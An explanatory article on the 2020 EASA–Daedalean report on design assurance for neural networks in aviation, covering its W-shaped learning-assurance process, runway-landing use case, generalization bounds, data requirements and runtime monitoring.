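# Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean and EASA's 2020 Report on Design Assurance for Neural Networks

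## Why aviation's software rules do not fit neural networks, and how the report came about

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, or CoDANN I, is a March 2020 technical report on how a neural network could gain approval for safety-critical use in aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the European Union, produced and published it with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops camera-based flight systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training program sets from examples. No engineer decides what each weight is for, but aviation's software rules assume that an engineer can give a reason for every line of code. The report therefore proposes a counterpart for learned components, called "learning assurance", with a W-shaped development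 process.

Luuk van Dijk, Daedalean's chief executive, holds a doctorate in physics and worked as a software engineer at Google and on flight software at SpaceX, according to Avionics News' *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Avionics* (2023). He founded the company in 2016 with Anna Chernova, a mathematical biologist and licensed helicopter pilot. Head reported in *How Daedalean plans to certify its AI-based autopilot* (2019) that the founders began with the list of tasks required for a commercial helicopter licence. By their count, 30 to 40 percent of those tasks depend on the pilot's eyes. Computers had only recently become good at visual tasks, through neural networks, which nobody knew how to certify.

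### How regulators approve airborne software

Testing alone cannot show that a complex program is safe, because nobody can try every input. Aviation therefore relies on development assurance, in which regulators gain confidence in a system from how its makers specify, build and verify it, and from the records they keep. The two most relevant standards are ED-79A/ARP4754A, which covers the development of aircraft systems, and ED-12C/DO-178C, which covers the software inside them. Each has two names because a European and an American body publish it under their own numbers.

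The work follows a pattern that engineers draw as a V. They start at the top left by writing down what the whole system must do, then move down, breaking this into requirements for subsystems and then for individual pieces of software and hardware. They write the code at the bottom, then work up the right side, checking each level against the requirements at the same level on the left.

DO-178C also requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code, as Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) explain in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. Suppose that a system must sound an alarm below 500 feet. A reviewer can find the code that checks the altitude, and the test that takes a simulated aircraft from 501 feet to 499. Tracing requirements to code reveals anything the programmers left out, while tracing code to requirements reveals anything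 extra they put in, such as a forgotten branch that silences the alarm.

The design assurance level (DAL) determines how much of this work a regulator expects. The scale runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, where failure has no effect on safety. In Avionics News, Hughes (2023) describes a level C failure as one that could reduce the safety margin and increase the pilot's workload. Daedalean considered level C appropriate for its first product, which assists a human pilot.

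### How a network learns its task

Daedalean trains its networks by supervised learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up by the same partners, defines this as finding a model *f̂* that approximates a function *f* from inputs *X* to outputs *Y*, where *f* is too complicated to program by hand. The developer works from example pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), or more realistically (*x*, *f*(*x*) + *δ*), where *δ* is a small measurement or labelling error. For a landing aid, *x* could be a camera image and *f*(*x*) the runway's position in it, with *δ* the annotator's error in marking that position.

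During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's answers with the human annotators' and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. Van Dijk told TechRadar that the network has millions of these weights, too many for any person to monitor. Once the answers are good enough, the developers freeze the network, and it computes the same function from then on.

Developers use three datasets. They fit models to the training dataset, then use the validation dataset to compare the candidates and choose one. They set the test dataset aside until the end, so that they can measure the chosen model on examples that were not used to train or choose it. If they kept choosing models by their test scores, those scores would overstate how well the chosen model performs.

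Engineers accept this trouble because trained networks do much better than conventional algorithms on camera images. Gariel and colleagues, engineers at the San Francisco company Xwing, point out that a radar sends out its own signal and that physics describes every step from the pulse to the detection, so engineers can analyse it from the bottom up. A camera image changes with light and weather, and it contains no direct measurement of distance to help separate an aircraft from the background. Nobody can model all of that, so engineers must work from the top down, training a network first and then establishing statistically whether it performs well enough.

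### Where traceability breaks down

Gariel and colleagues list five things that determine what a network does on a given occasion: the code that trained it, its initial weights, the training data, the code that runs it, and the input image. DO-178C was written for code, but the code that runs a network is the least informative of the five. It consists largely of multiplications and additions, and the same program could run a network that finds runways or one that finds cats. A developer could trace every line of it to a requirement and still have no evidence that the network recognises a runway.

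That ability lies in the network's weights. A requirement such as "detect the runway from three nautical miles" does not break down into smaller requirements that individual weights fulfil, so a reviewer cannot point to where the developers implemented it. Nobody can work backwards from the weights to remove those that do something unwanted either, because no weight has a stated purpose.

Much of the existing process still applies. Gariel and colleagues separate a network's runtime requirements, such as speed, determinism and freedom from execution errors, from its performance requirements, and hold that traditional methods can verify the runtime part. Van Dijk had similarly told Head in 2019, during the project with EASA, that existing safety and assurance processes should work mostly unmodified, and that he expected to need something new only for the design requirements of the subsystem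 containing the network. He called this an assumption that the project was examining. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a shift in tracing from the code alone towards the data, whose origin and handling developers can record even when they cannot interpret the weights.

### The difficulties on EASA's list

EASA had set out the problem in its own terms a month before the report appeared. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* of February 2020, EASA (2020) named eight difficulties with machine learning:

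- Traditional development assurance does not suit it. The work that matters moves into preparing data, choosing an architecture and algorithm, and tuning the settings of the training run.
- Developers struggle to keep a complete description of the intended function, because the behaviour is contained in the dataset. Missing or wrong examples change the function itself.
- The behaviour is hard to predict and explain. A network with fixed weights is deterministic, but its answer to a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data.
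- Nobody can guarantee robustness or the absence of unintended functions. A change in the input too small for a person to notice may alter the output.
- There are no standard methods for evaluating performance in operation.
- Models suffer from bias (errors that come from wrong assumptions in the learning process) and variance (oversensitivity to the particular examples used).
- Some architectures are more complex than others. EASA expected to manage the convolutional networks common in image recognition, if developers bound them properly, but saw harder problems in recurrent networks, which contain feedback loops.
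- A system may go on learning in service, which EASA called incompatible with current certification processes.

These do not all matter equally for a system like Daedalean's. The last disappears if the developer freezes the network before flight, and van Dijk had already ruled out learning in the air when he spoke to Head, saying he would no longer know how to prove anything about the system. The second and fourth, which together remove both halves of traceability, are the central problem.

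EASA thought the existing certification rules for aircraft design, including the paragraph on system safety for large aeroplanes (CS 25.1309), could still apply to a system containing a neural network. But it lacked a means of compliance, an agreed way for an applicant to show that the system meets the rule. It conceded that existing development assurance methods were inadequate for the layers of a design that rely on learning, and proposed to examine the correctness and completeness of datasets, bias, and measured accuracy instead.

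Learning assurance was one of four "building blocks" in the roadmap. The others were an analysis of trustworthiness based on the EU's ethical guidelines, explainability, and measures to limit the damage if people cannot understand a system's inner workings well enough, such as a conventional backup system. EASA also sorted applications into Level 1 (assistance to a human), Level 2 (collaboration between human and machine) and Level 3 (more autonomous machines). It expected the first approvals in 2025 and autonomous commercial air transport from about 2035, based on the industry's plans.

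### Van Dijk's case for measuring performance

Van Dijk begins his public argument by narrowing the task. At an online event in 2020 covered by Aviation Today, he said he preferred to speak of machine learning systems, to avoid the idea of a "magic black box". He described taking a well-defined part of flying, such as spotting other aircraft or recognising a runway, and building a component for it. He made much the same point in AIN's *Daedalean building blocks toward AI powered autonomy* (2024), saying that the company was not building a "massive AI brain" and had to work within the bounds of what it could certify.

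He called the common complaint that neural networks are non-deterministic a red herring. The system is reproducible, and engineers can analyse it. The randomness is in the outside world, in the weather, the light and whatever is on the runway. He said conventional avionics deals with such uncertainty by outlawing it and handing it to the human pilot. A system that takes over the pilot's visual tasks has to handle it, so its developers must show that the lab data represents the conditions the system will meet in flight.

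Van Dijk said that nothing in the DO-178C process guarantees that software will fail no more than once in 10<sup>7</sup> hours of flight, and that this already makes software an exception among an aircraft's systems. This implies that statistical evidence about a network would be less foreign to aviation than it looks. His remark is fair, because following a process is indirect evidence of safety. But ten million hours is more than eleven centuries of continuous flying, and no test aircraft can measure a failure rate that low directly. Van Dijk's alternative therefore depends on the data being representative, which is hard to establish for the open sky.

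He told the same audience that regulators should not step aside for the new technology, and that the public should not be satisfied until developers had proved it safe.

Daedalean's message on explainability changed in emphasis between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 van Dijk told Head that the company had tools to look inside its networks and could make testable predictions about their behaviour in critical situations. By September 2022 the company was warning against expecting too much of such tools. Future Transport-News' *Explainable AI* (2022) carries the company's description of a video on whether explainable AI could make DO-178C applicable to neural networks. The answer is "We think not". The description names no speaker, so the words are Daedalean's and not necessarily van Dijk's. In place of explanations, the company recommends demonstrating generalization, meaning that performance carries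 over to new data, and quantifying "domain gaps", the differences between development conditions and conditions of use.

The two statements are compatible. EASA's roadmap gives the example of a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Explaining the network's answers would expose that fault, and the developers could then repair the dataset. But even many such explanations would not supply the chain from requirement to implementation that DO-178C requires. Gariel and colleagues, who worked for a different company, likewise concluded that methods for interpreting networks do not make them as interpretable as traditional software.

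### The project and its standing

EASA and Daedalean worked under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which the agency uses to support projects at the conceptual stage. The company gets access to EASA's technical expertise and safety culture, while the agency sees a new technology early and can look for gaps in its rules. EASA acknowledged in the roadmap that it needed this, warning of a knowledge gap between its staff and the industry's experts.

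Guillaume Soudain, a senior software expert who managed EASA's AI project, led the work for the agency, and David Haber, head of machine learning, led it for Daedalean. Van Dijk was the company's public voice on the project. He appears as founder and chief executive in the joint press release, reprinted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). He is also a listed author of CoDANN II.

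The project ran from July 2019 to March 2020, which the partners count as ten months. Cima and colleagues put the full report at 135 pages and the public extract at 104. Other sources give different page counts, such as Hughes's 77 out of 110, but the partners' own figure is better, and CleanTechnica's *Europe Gets One Step Closer To AI-Piloted Drones & eVTOL Aircraft* (2020) also gave 104 pages within days of publication.

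Aviation Today dated the extract's publication to 1 April 2020, while Cima and colleagues give March. The press release is dated March and begins with the word "Yesterday", so the extract must have come out by 30 March. The news probably reached the trade press on 1 April.

The report is not binding. EASA announced it as a "first major step" in defining learning assurance and explained that the project had addressed the challenges under certain assumptions and for one specific use case. Applicable guidance was to follow once the agency had generalised and completed the results, so an applicant could not rely on the report as an accepted means of compliance. CoDANN II, which came out of a second contract of the same kind, includes a disclaimer that its contents are for information only, are not binding advice, and should create no expectations about future certification.

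Daedalean also had a product to sell, and the project's use case, visual landing guidance, was one of its core developments. On its website, Daedalean later called the two reports with EASA "important pre-work" for certifying neural networks. It planned to reach DAL C in 2023 for traffic detection and for landing guidance as a pilot's aid, then DAL B in 2024 for emergency automatic landing. Innovation Partnership Contracts exist to bring such companies in, and few others could have supplied a working system to study. Still, Daedalean was helping to develop standards that it hoped its own products would meet. This matters most for the boldest claim in the joint press release, that the project's calculations are evidence that developers can guarantee a neural network's safety to the standard its function demands. EASA left that claim out of its own announcement.

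## Learning assurance and the W-shaped process, step by step

Learning assurance is a planned, documented way of developing a component from data so that its developers can show how well it will perform on inputs outside that data. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) expresses the aim as an implication taken from CoDANN I: if developers control how they build their datasets, and the model performs well during design, then it will also perform well in operation, within limits the developers can quantify. Some steps of the process establish those two conditions, and others ensure that the conclusion still holds after the model moves from the training computers to an aircraft.

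In ordinary software, people introduce errors when they write the requirements, design and code, so reviewers look for them there. Errors in a learned component can also come from the data, the choices made before training, or the training run. Learning assurance adds checks on all of these to existing development assurance. ED-79A/ARP4754A still governs the requirements at the start and their verification at the end. DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, ED-80/DO-254, still apply to the program and the electronics that run the network.

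### The landing guidance system

The report's running example is Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which guides the pilot of a small aircraft towards a hard-surface runway in daylight and good visibility. EASA describes the system in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, drawing on CoDANN I and the study by Balduzzi and colleagues. Daedalean staff, including van Dijk and Chernova, wrote that study in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

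A forward-looking camera supplies the images. The system finds the runways in view, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, the cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is left or right of the planned approach path, and how far above or below it. An instrument landing system gives pilots similar information but needs radio transmitters on the ground.

EASA describes a network that receives colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. It determines whether an image contains a runway, draws a box around the runway and locates its four corners. EASA divides the system into 22 functions and gives the network only two: finding the runway's position in an image, and computing its geometry from a cropped image.

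Conventional components do everything else. One program prepares the image for the network. Others calculate the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, smooth these estimates over time and compute the deviation from the approach path. Monitoring software checks the camera, the images and the system's health, and determines whether to show any guidance.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a later version with two networks. The first searches the full 3,000-by-4,096-pixel camera image for runways. The second receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the selected runway and outputs six geometric quantities instead of the corners.

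### Why the shape is a W

In the ordinary V-shaped process, engineers write code at the bottom of the V and verify it on the way up. A neural network must be verified more than once, because developers create it in one environment and use it in another. Daedalean trained its network on a cluster of graphics processors, using the open-source library TensorFlow. An aircraft needs certifiable hardware that produces every output on time. Moving the network to that hardware means rewriting the program that computes it, and sometimes changing the network too.

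Developers therefore verify the network twice. On the first downstroke of the W, they start from the requirements, prepare the data and the learning process, and train the model. They verify the trained model at the middle peak. On the second downstroke they implement the model on the aircraft's hardware, and on the last upstroke they verify the result, which is why *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* calls the W a double V.

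Developers may return to an earlier step, for example to collect more images if the model performs poorly or a test uncovers a bias in the data. Balduzzi and colleagues compare this to the problem reports of conventional development. The developers document the departure from the planned order and check that it has not undermined the evidence gathered so far.

### Requirements and data

In requirements management, engineers derive what the learned component must do from what the aircraft system must do. For the landing system, they must first define its operating conditions. Balduzzi and colleagues chose distances of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway, approach angles of 2.5 to 8 degrees, visibility above 4 kilometres and a sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon. They also required that the system not mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for a usable runway.

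This step produces written requirements and a preliminary safety assessment. EASA assumed that the system could contribute to failures up to the "hazardous" category, and warned that connecting it to an autopilot could make those failures more severe. The step should also catch a vague or incomplete definition of the task. If the requirement were only to "detect runways in good weather", the people collecting images would have to decide for themselves what good weather is.

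The example is weakest on requirements. EASA acknowledges that neither CoDANN I nor the FAA study explicitly sets out complete requirements for the system and its components, which would be central to a real assessment.

Data management turns the operating conditions into datasets. Daedalean's engineers listed the parameters that the images had to cover, including altitude, distance, lateral deviation, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast. Annotators then marked the four runway corners in every image. Reviewers checked the annotations by hand and by statistical sampling under ISO 2859-1, an inspection standard.

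Next, the developers divide the images into training, validation and test datasets. Daedalean split the data by runway and landing, so that the validation and test datasets did not consist only of runways used in training. Consecutive images from one landing are nearly identical, so with a random split, a network could do well on the test dataset by recognising places from the training images. Independent groups created the development data and the test data, and the developers had no access to the test dataset.

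The evidence from this step is the datasets and a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and how software later altered it, with checksums to detect corruption. Reviewers can use this evidence to find wrong labels, conditions the data doesn't cover and overlap between datasets.

### Preparing and training the model

In learning process management, developers choose the types of network to try, the training software and settings, and the metrics for judging the result before training begins. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend setting the target values in advance, as in any scientific work.

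For deciding whether a runway is present, EASA's use case, following CoDANN I, uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported runways that are real, and recall is the share of real runways that the network reports. For the box around the runway, it uses the Jaccard distance between the predicted box *A* and the correct box *B*:

*d*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The fraction is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have a distance of 0, and boxes that do not overlap have a distance of 1.

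The system must also give good guidance, which a good score on such a metric does not guarantee. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the calculated altitude depends on the angle between the two sides of the runway in the image. A small error in the position of one corner can therefore produce a large error in altitude. Trees can also hide a corner completely. Partly for these reasons, they replaced the corners with other geometric quantities.

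The developers record their choices and the reasons for them. From this record, a reader should be able to spot a metric that has little to do with landing safely, a network too complex for the available data, or a target lowered after a disappointing result.

During model training, the engineers train and validate models with different settings until they can select one. For each experiment they document the purpose, the expected result and the settings. They must also show that the metrics, targets and training software stayed the same throughout, and that no test image entered the training or validation data.

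The main danger is overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning the general pattern. A model that does much better on the training dataset than on the validation dataset has probably overfitted. Daedalean also repeated the training on different subsets of the data to check that the result did not depend heavily on a few images.

Engineers disagree about how much of this record a regulator needs. *Formal and Practical Elements* argues that the finished model and a test dataset hidden from its developers are enough, because an assessor can use them to rebuild the model and measure its performance. This would simplify certification, but a mistake in the test dataset could go unnoticed. The W-shaped process gives reviewers other places to find such a mistake, though it produces more paperwork.

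### Testing the trained model

In learning process verification, the developers evaluate the selected model on the test dataset and compare the result with its earlier scores. If performance drops sharply, the model has not generalised.

They also study the individual errors, because an acceptable average can hide a consistent failure on one kind of runway. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred parts of the runway images and measured how the network's output changed, to see which parts it relies on. EASA points out that this analysis can reveal that the network depends on unusual runway markings or objects beside the runway.

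The test results go into a summary of the learning process, and the failure cases go to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that the difference between test and training scores is not yet a formal estimate of the error in operation. Such an estimate requires a separate statistical argument.

CoDANN I was unclear about when developers should use the test dataset. In CoDANN II, Cima and colleagues call the wording on page 44 of the first report "somewhat misleading" and correct it. The repeated cycle of training and validation happens entirely within model training and does not use the test dataset. Developers may evaluate several models on the test dataset, but only under careful control, because choosing among them by their test scores would inflate those scores.

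### Moving the model to the aircraft

Model implementation begins with a network tied to the software used to train it. Engineers export the network to an exchange format, remove functions used only for training, and build a version for the aircraft's hardware. Balduzzi and colleagues expect that hardware to be a chip with configurable circuits (an FPGA) or one made for a specific task (an ASIC), rather than a graphics processor.

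The engineers may also have to make the network smaller or faster. They can prune it, by removing weights or connections that contribute little, or quantise it, by storing its numbers with less precision. Either change can alter the network's outputs, so the engineers record every transformation and any differences between the two platforms, and assess their effects. This should catch conversion mistakes, such as a function that still behaves as it did during training.

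Inference model verification is the second round of testing, done on the converted network. Engineers check conventional software properties, such as execution time and memory use, and repeat the measurements of accuracy and robustness. Daedalean's strategy was to do most of the verification at this stage. Because it tested the output of the uncertified training software, the company needed to place little trust in the software itself.

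The step is now called "inference model verification and integration". The longer name covers putting the network back among the conventional components and studying how its errors affect the guidance. The results should show whether the complete chain is fast and accurate enough, which it may not be even if every part passed its own tests.

Daedalean's test flights with the FAA in Florida in March 2021 revealed two faults of this kind. The prototype's computer could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds, so the system briefly lost track of it during sharp manoeuvres. On another runway, the system underestimated distance and altitude because the database contained a slightly wrong runway width. Testing the trained network alone would not have exposed either problem.

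### Checking the data and the whole system

Data verification comes near the end because developers may have changed the datasets along the way. Reviewers confirm that the data still matches the requirements and that nobody used the test dataset to improve the model. Daedalean's evidence for the second point was that nobody had annotated the test images until the test phase began. Reviewers also use the model's behaviour to check whether the engineers identified the operating conditions correctly. If the network fails in a situation that should be routine, the original list of conditions may be incomplete.

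This step also has a new name, "independent data and learning verification". In November 2020, the slides for EASA's *VTOL Symposium 2020* (2020) still showed the original names of both steps. EASA changed them in its first machine learning guidance, opened for consultation in April 2021, and Cima and colleagues note the changes in CoDANN II. The new name better describes the work, since reviewers also check the training and operating environments and look for unexplained differences between the trained network and the one on the aircraft. They record that each earlier step produced what the plan required.

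Requirements verification again follows established practice under ED-79A/ARP4754A. Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from the first step, link each result to a requirement, and look for failures that appear only when everything works together in realistic conditions. On one of the Florida flights, the prototype briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The aircraft was cruising between airports, outside the conditions for landing guidance, but Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that a safety analysis has to address such false detections.

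The flights were a research demonstration, well short of a certification test. The prototype ran on uncertified commercial hardware, and the team had disabled the component that detects out-of-distribution inputs because it was unfinished. Balduzzi and colleagues devote about eight pages to data management but only two to the last four steps combined. Their study therefore supports the first half of the W much better than the second.

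### What the report left out

CoDANN I covers supervised learning, particularly with deep neural networks. It does not cover systems that learn by trial and error, find patterns in unlabelled data or continue learning once in service.

The report covers little about the hardware and software that run the network. Cima and colleagues explain that the first project mostly examined generalization and performance separately from the environments in which developers train and deploy a model. CoDANN I therefore gives more of an outline than a method for the steps after the middle peak of the W.

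CoDANN II added detail to much of this outline. Its main requirement for deployment is that a model keep its performance guarantees when it is transferred to the aircraft. It also examined explainability, how to detect unfamiliar inputs, and how to assign assurance levels to the network and the components around it. Its example was a different Daedalean product, which detects other aircraft. The appendix that the partners added in 2024 covers graphics processors, which the landing system's prototype had used in flight.

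Cima and colleagues state that the two projects together investigated every step of the W. They identify the remaining work as further research, standards development and trial certifications.

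## What the report requires of generalization and data

Developers can measure a network's errors only on images they have collected and labelled, but safety depends on images the aircraft has yet to meet. CoDANN I connects the two through three quantities. The in-sample error is the average error over a dataset *D* of *n* examples:

*E*<sub>in</sub> = (1/*n*) · Σ *m*(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *f̂*(*x*<sub>i</sub>))

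The metric *m* is 0 for a perfect answer and larger for a worse one. It could be the Jaccard distance, or 1 when the network misses a runway and 0 when it finds it. The out-of-sample error, *E*<sub>out</sub>, is the average of *m* over every input the system could receive, weighted by each input's probability. The generalization gap is the absolute difference between the out-of-sample and in-sample errors, |*E*<sub>out</sub> − *E*<sub>in</sub>|.

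Developers have to show both that the measured error is low and that the gap is small. A network that misses half the runways in the laboratory and half in the air has no gap, but it still performs badly.

### The form of the guarantee

Nobody can compute *E*<sub>out</sub> directly, because that would take every possible image. The report instead seeks a bound that holds with high probability:

P(|*E*<sub>out</sub> − *E*<sub>in</sub>| < *ε*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

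Cima and colleagues restate the result in the form an engineer would use. For every metric of interest, the expected error in operation is below the measured error plus *ε*, and *ε* shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

The parameter *δ* is the chance that the developers happened to collect a misleading dataset. If many teams each collected a fresh dataset of the same size, at most a fraction *δ* of them would get a false bound. It is easy to mistake *δ* for the chance of an accident or the share of images on which the network fails.

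EASA describes Daedalean's approach as a combination of "complexity-based" and "evaluation-based" bounds. A complexity-based bound covers every network that the training program could have produced, so it holds for whichever one training selects, and developers can apply it to the training data itself. But *ε* grows with the complexity of this class of networks.

Deep networks often require too much data for this to be practical. For example, using numbers that come from neither CoDANN report, a network with one million 32-bit weights can take up to 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> different forms. The simplest bound over all of them needs about 111 billion independent images to keep *ε* at 0.01. Sharper measures of complexity reduce this number, but often leave a bound too loose to be useful.

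An evaluation-based bound concerns a single network that the developers fixed before they opened the test dataset. If the metric lies between 0 and 1 and the samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed:

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

The following figures are again only an illustration. For *δ* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, the logarithm is about 14.5, so *ε* = 0.01 requires about 72,500 independent samples and *ε* = 0.001 requires 7.25 million. Reducing *ε* increases the number of samples far more than reducing *δ* does. Making *ε* ten times smaller multiplies the number by a hundred, whereas making *δ* a thousand times smaller raises the first figure only to about 107,000. The formula does not include the number of weights.

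Comparing *k* networks on the same test dataset changes 2/*δ* in the formula to 2*k*/*δ*. For a hundred networks and *ε* = 0.01, the requirement rises modestly, from 72,500 samples to about 95,600. But the developers must fix all hundred networks before seeing any scores. If they study the test errors, adjust the network and test again, the formula no longer applies, because the network now depends on the test dataset. CoDANN II's correction to page 44 of the first report guards against this.

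Hoeffding's inequality also requires more tests than necessary when errors are rare. If a network makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its error rate is below ln(1/*δ*)/*n* with confidence 1 − *δ*. At *δ* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, about 138,000 tests without an error are enough to bound the error rate at 10<sup>−4</sup>, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would require 725 million.

Slides from Airbus contain a real bound of this sharper kind. Its engineers wanted a network that would overestimate an aircraft's braking distance, so that its mistakes would be safe. Networks trained in the usual way were accurate on average but had probabilities of 53 and 55 percent of underestimating the distance. After the engineers changed the training objective, the network became less accurate but almost always overestimated. From 181,000 test samples, they estimated the probability of an underestimate to be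 at most 10<sup>−5</sup> and guaranteed that it was at most 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, with *δ* = 10<sup>−9</sup>. The guaranteed figure is forty times the estimate, but Hoeffding's inequality would have given a much weaker bound of about 0.008.

### What the data must satisfy

Each of these formulas assumes that the developers drew their samples independently from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Cima and colleagues require the development datasets and the in-flight images to come from the same distribution. The formulas therefore hold only if the report's data requirements are met.

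Completeness means that the data covers every condition the system will operate in. For runway images, engineers can check this by comparing the list of operating parameters with the system's requirements, then looking for combinations with no images, such as steep approaches in haze. Representativeness means that conditions occur in the right proportions and combinations. Cima and colleagues use the folklore example of a tank detector that relied entirely on the time of day. The remedy is to use equal numbers of photographs for each combination of time of day and presence or absence of a tank. For a landing system, developers would check that images without a runway are as varied in light and weather as images with one.

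Because a list of parameters covers only what its writers thought of, CoDANN I adds a "distribution discriminator", a program that estimates whether data belongs to the expected distribution. EASA's landing example uses ODIN, a published method for recognising out-of-distribution images. Cima and colleagues consider such a discriminator more powerful than a list and less subject to human bias, but harder to interpret.

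Labels must be accurate, and any errors that remain must not be systematic. Random mistakes of a few pixels partly cancel out, but if an annotator always marks the near edge of the runway too high, the network learns to do the same. EASA's example combines statistical tests for systematic errors with several independent annotators and reviewers. The reviewers also compare the labels with other data sources, which could include a runway's surveyed dimensions.

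The datasets must be independent of one another. *Formal and Practical Elements* applies a rule like Daedalean's to Xwing's landing system, so that images from the same landing sequence may not appear in both the training and the test datasets. It also proposes that a certification team take its share of the data from every collection campaign before releasing the rest to the developers.

Xwing differs from Daedalean on whether the test runways should be new to the network. It trains on all 65 airports that its cargo airline serves, and calls this "healthy" overfitting. This is defensible for an aircraft that flies only to those airports, since they are the whole population of interest, but it gives no assurance about any other airport.

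Synthetic images can show conditions that are rare or dangerous to fly in, but the network may learn features that come from the graphics software. Xwing trained on about 28,000 images, 5,000 of them rendered, and used no rendered images in its test dataset. It recommends validating any simulator with flight tests. Editing real images carries a related risk. Cima and colleagues point out that brightening a very dark image does not restore information the camera failed to capture, so the result still differs from a well-lit image.

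Developers have little help with these checks. According to slides from MLEAP, EASA's later research project on machine learning approval, completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed, and few tools exist for them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that regulators still offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

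### From an error in one image to a failure in flight

The safety assessment has to connect a bound on the error per image to a failure rate for the system. It starts from the consequences of a failure, which for the landing aid can be hazardous. The conventional scale that *Formal and Practical Elements* reproduces allows a hazardous failure at most once in 10<sup>7</sup> flight hours.

No realistic test dataset could show that a network alone is this reliable. Even if the network made no errors, supporting an error rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> per image at *δ* = 10<sup>−6</sup> would take 138 million independent images. The assessment therefore relies partly on conventional software around the network.

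The first such component is a filter, which combines the network's outputs over successive images with what is known about the aircraft's motion. Suppose, for illustration, that the network errs on 1 percent of images and processes 600 during an approach. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 99.8 percent. But if the filter gives wrong guidance only after five consecutive errors, the probability that any given run of five images will cause it to do so is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>−10</sup>.

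This improvement depends on the errors being independent. If each error makes the next 90 percent likely, the probability of five in a row is 0.01 × 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 in 150. Cima and colleagues write that a network can get a single peculiar image wrong, in which case changing a few pixels restores the right answer, but that errors can also persist from one image to the next when the aircraft is in a region where training data was scarce.

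Filters also usually assume that errors average out to zero. But a network can satisfy the bound on average error while always placing the runway two metres too far left, and averaging will not remove that offset. Cima and colleagues propose correcting the training data or, where that fails, finding the conditions in which the offset occurs and handling them separately. They also warn against using a network's confidence scores in the filter without checking them. About 30 percent of answers given with 70 percent confidence should be wrong, but modern networks' scores are often inaccurate until developers recalibrate them.

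A runtime monitor deals with the remaining errors by detecting when the guidance may be unreliable. In EASA's landing example, the system's outputs are disabled when the monitor detects an out-of-distribution input or high uncertainty. CoDANN II classifies the failure of a traffic detector as minor if the detector warns the pilot. An unannounced failure is major, or hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat. On an autonomous aircraft, an unannounced failure with a threat present is catastrophic.

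An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values, too many for most statistical tests. Engineers therefore reduce it to a few numbers, such as brightness, contrast and entropy (a measure of texture), or train a second network to compress it. If these numbers have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but an unfamiliar scene can still have ordinary brightness and contrast. The report therefore requires engineers to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs will go undetected and to include this probability in the system's failure rate, along with the network's own errors.

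Some engineers would rely on monitors much more heavily. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a network steers a taxiing aircraft while monitors based on GPS, inertial sensors and conventional computer vision can slow or stop it. Cima and colleagues accept this design where a simple safe action exists, but an aircraft on final approach cannot just stop. Recognising a blocked runway may also be as hard as the task being monitored. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, and the guidance could still fail often. They conclude that such a monitor cannot lower the assurance level required of the combined network, filter and out-of-distribution detector.

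### Whether the required safety is feasible

According to Aviation Today (2021), CoDANN I established that neural networks are technically feasible in safety-critical avionics. The joint press release went further and claimed guaranteed safety. EASA's slides for its *VTOL Symposium 2020* were more cautious, saying that traditional safety assessment is compatible with neural networks "with some adaptations".

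The mathematics supports the claim that a moderately reliable network can be part of a very reliable system if its data represents the operating conditions, its errors do not persist across images, and the monitor catches most of the remaining errors. Whether a given product meets these conditions is an empirical question. The public version of CoDANN II gives little help in answering it for the traffic detector, because the partners removed the fault trees, the tracking analysis and the assurance level assignments as confidential.

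Correlation between images is the most immediate difficulty. Xwing's test dataset contains 3,488 images from only nine flights. If all the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give *ε* of about 0.046 at *δ* = 10<sup>−6</sup>. If only the flights are treated as independent, *ε* is about 0.9, and the bound gives almost no information. EASA reports that Daedalean responds by stating requirements for the errors over whole sequences of images. This is sound, but developers must then count sequences instead of images. Xwing's airline operated more than 400 flights a week, and at one approach per flight it would need about three and a half years to record 72,500 sequences.

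The bound also applies only to the distribution that the developers sampled. Cima and colleagues concede that incomplete descriptions of the operating conditions are among the most common pitfalls in practice. One Daedalean network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter, apparently because it had learned from pictures of a model whose rotor sits on a triangular mast. The proposed safeguards (the discriminator, the runtime monitor and tools that show which parts of an image influence the network) make a wrong distribution easier to notice, but they cannot confirm that the distribution is right.

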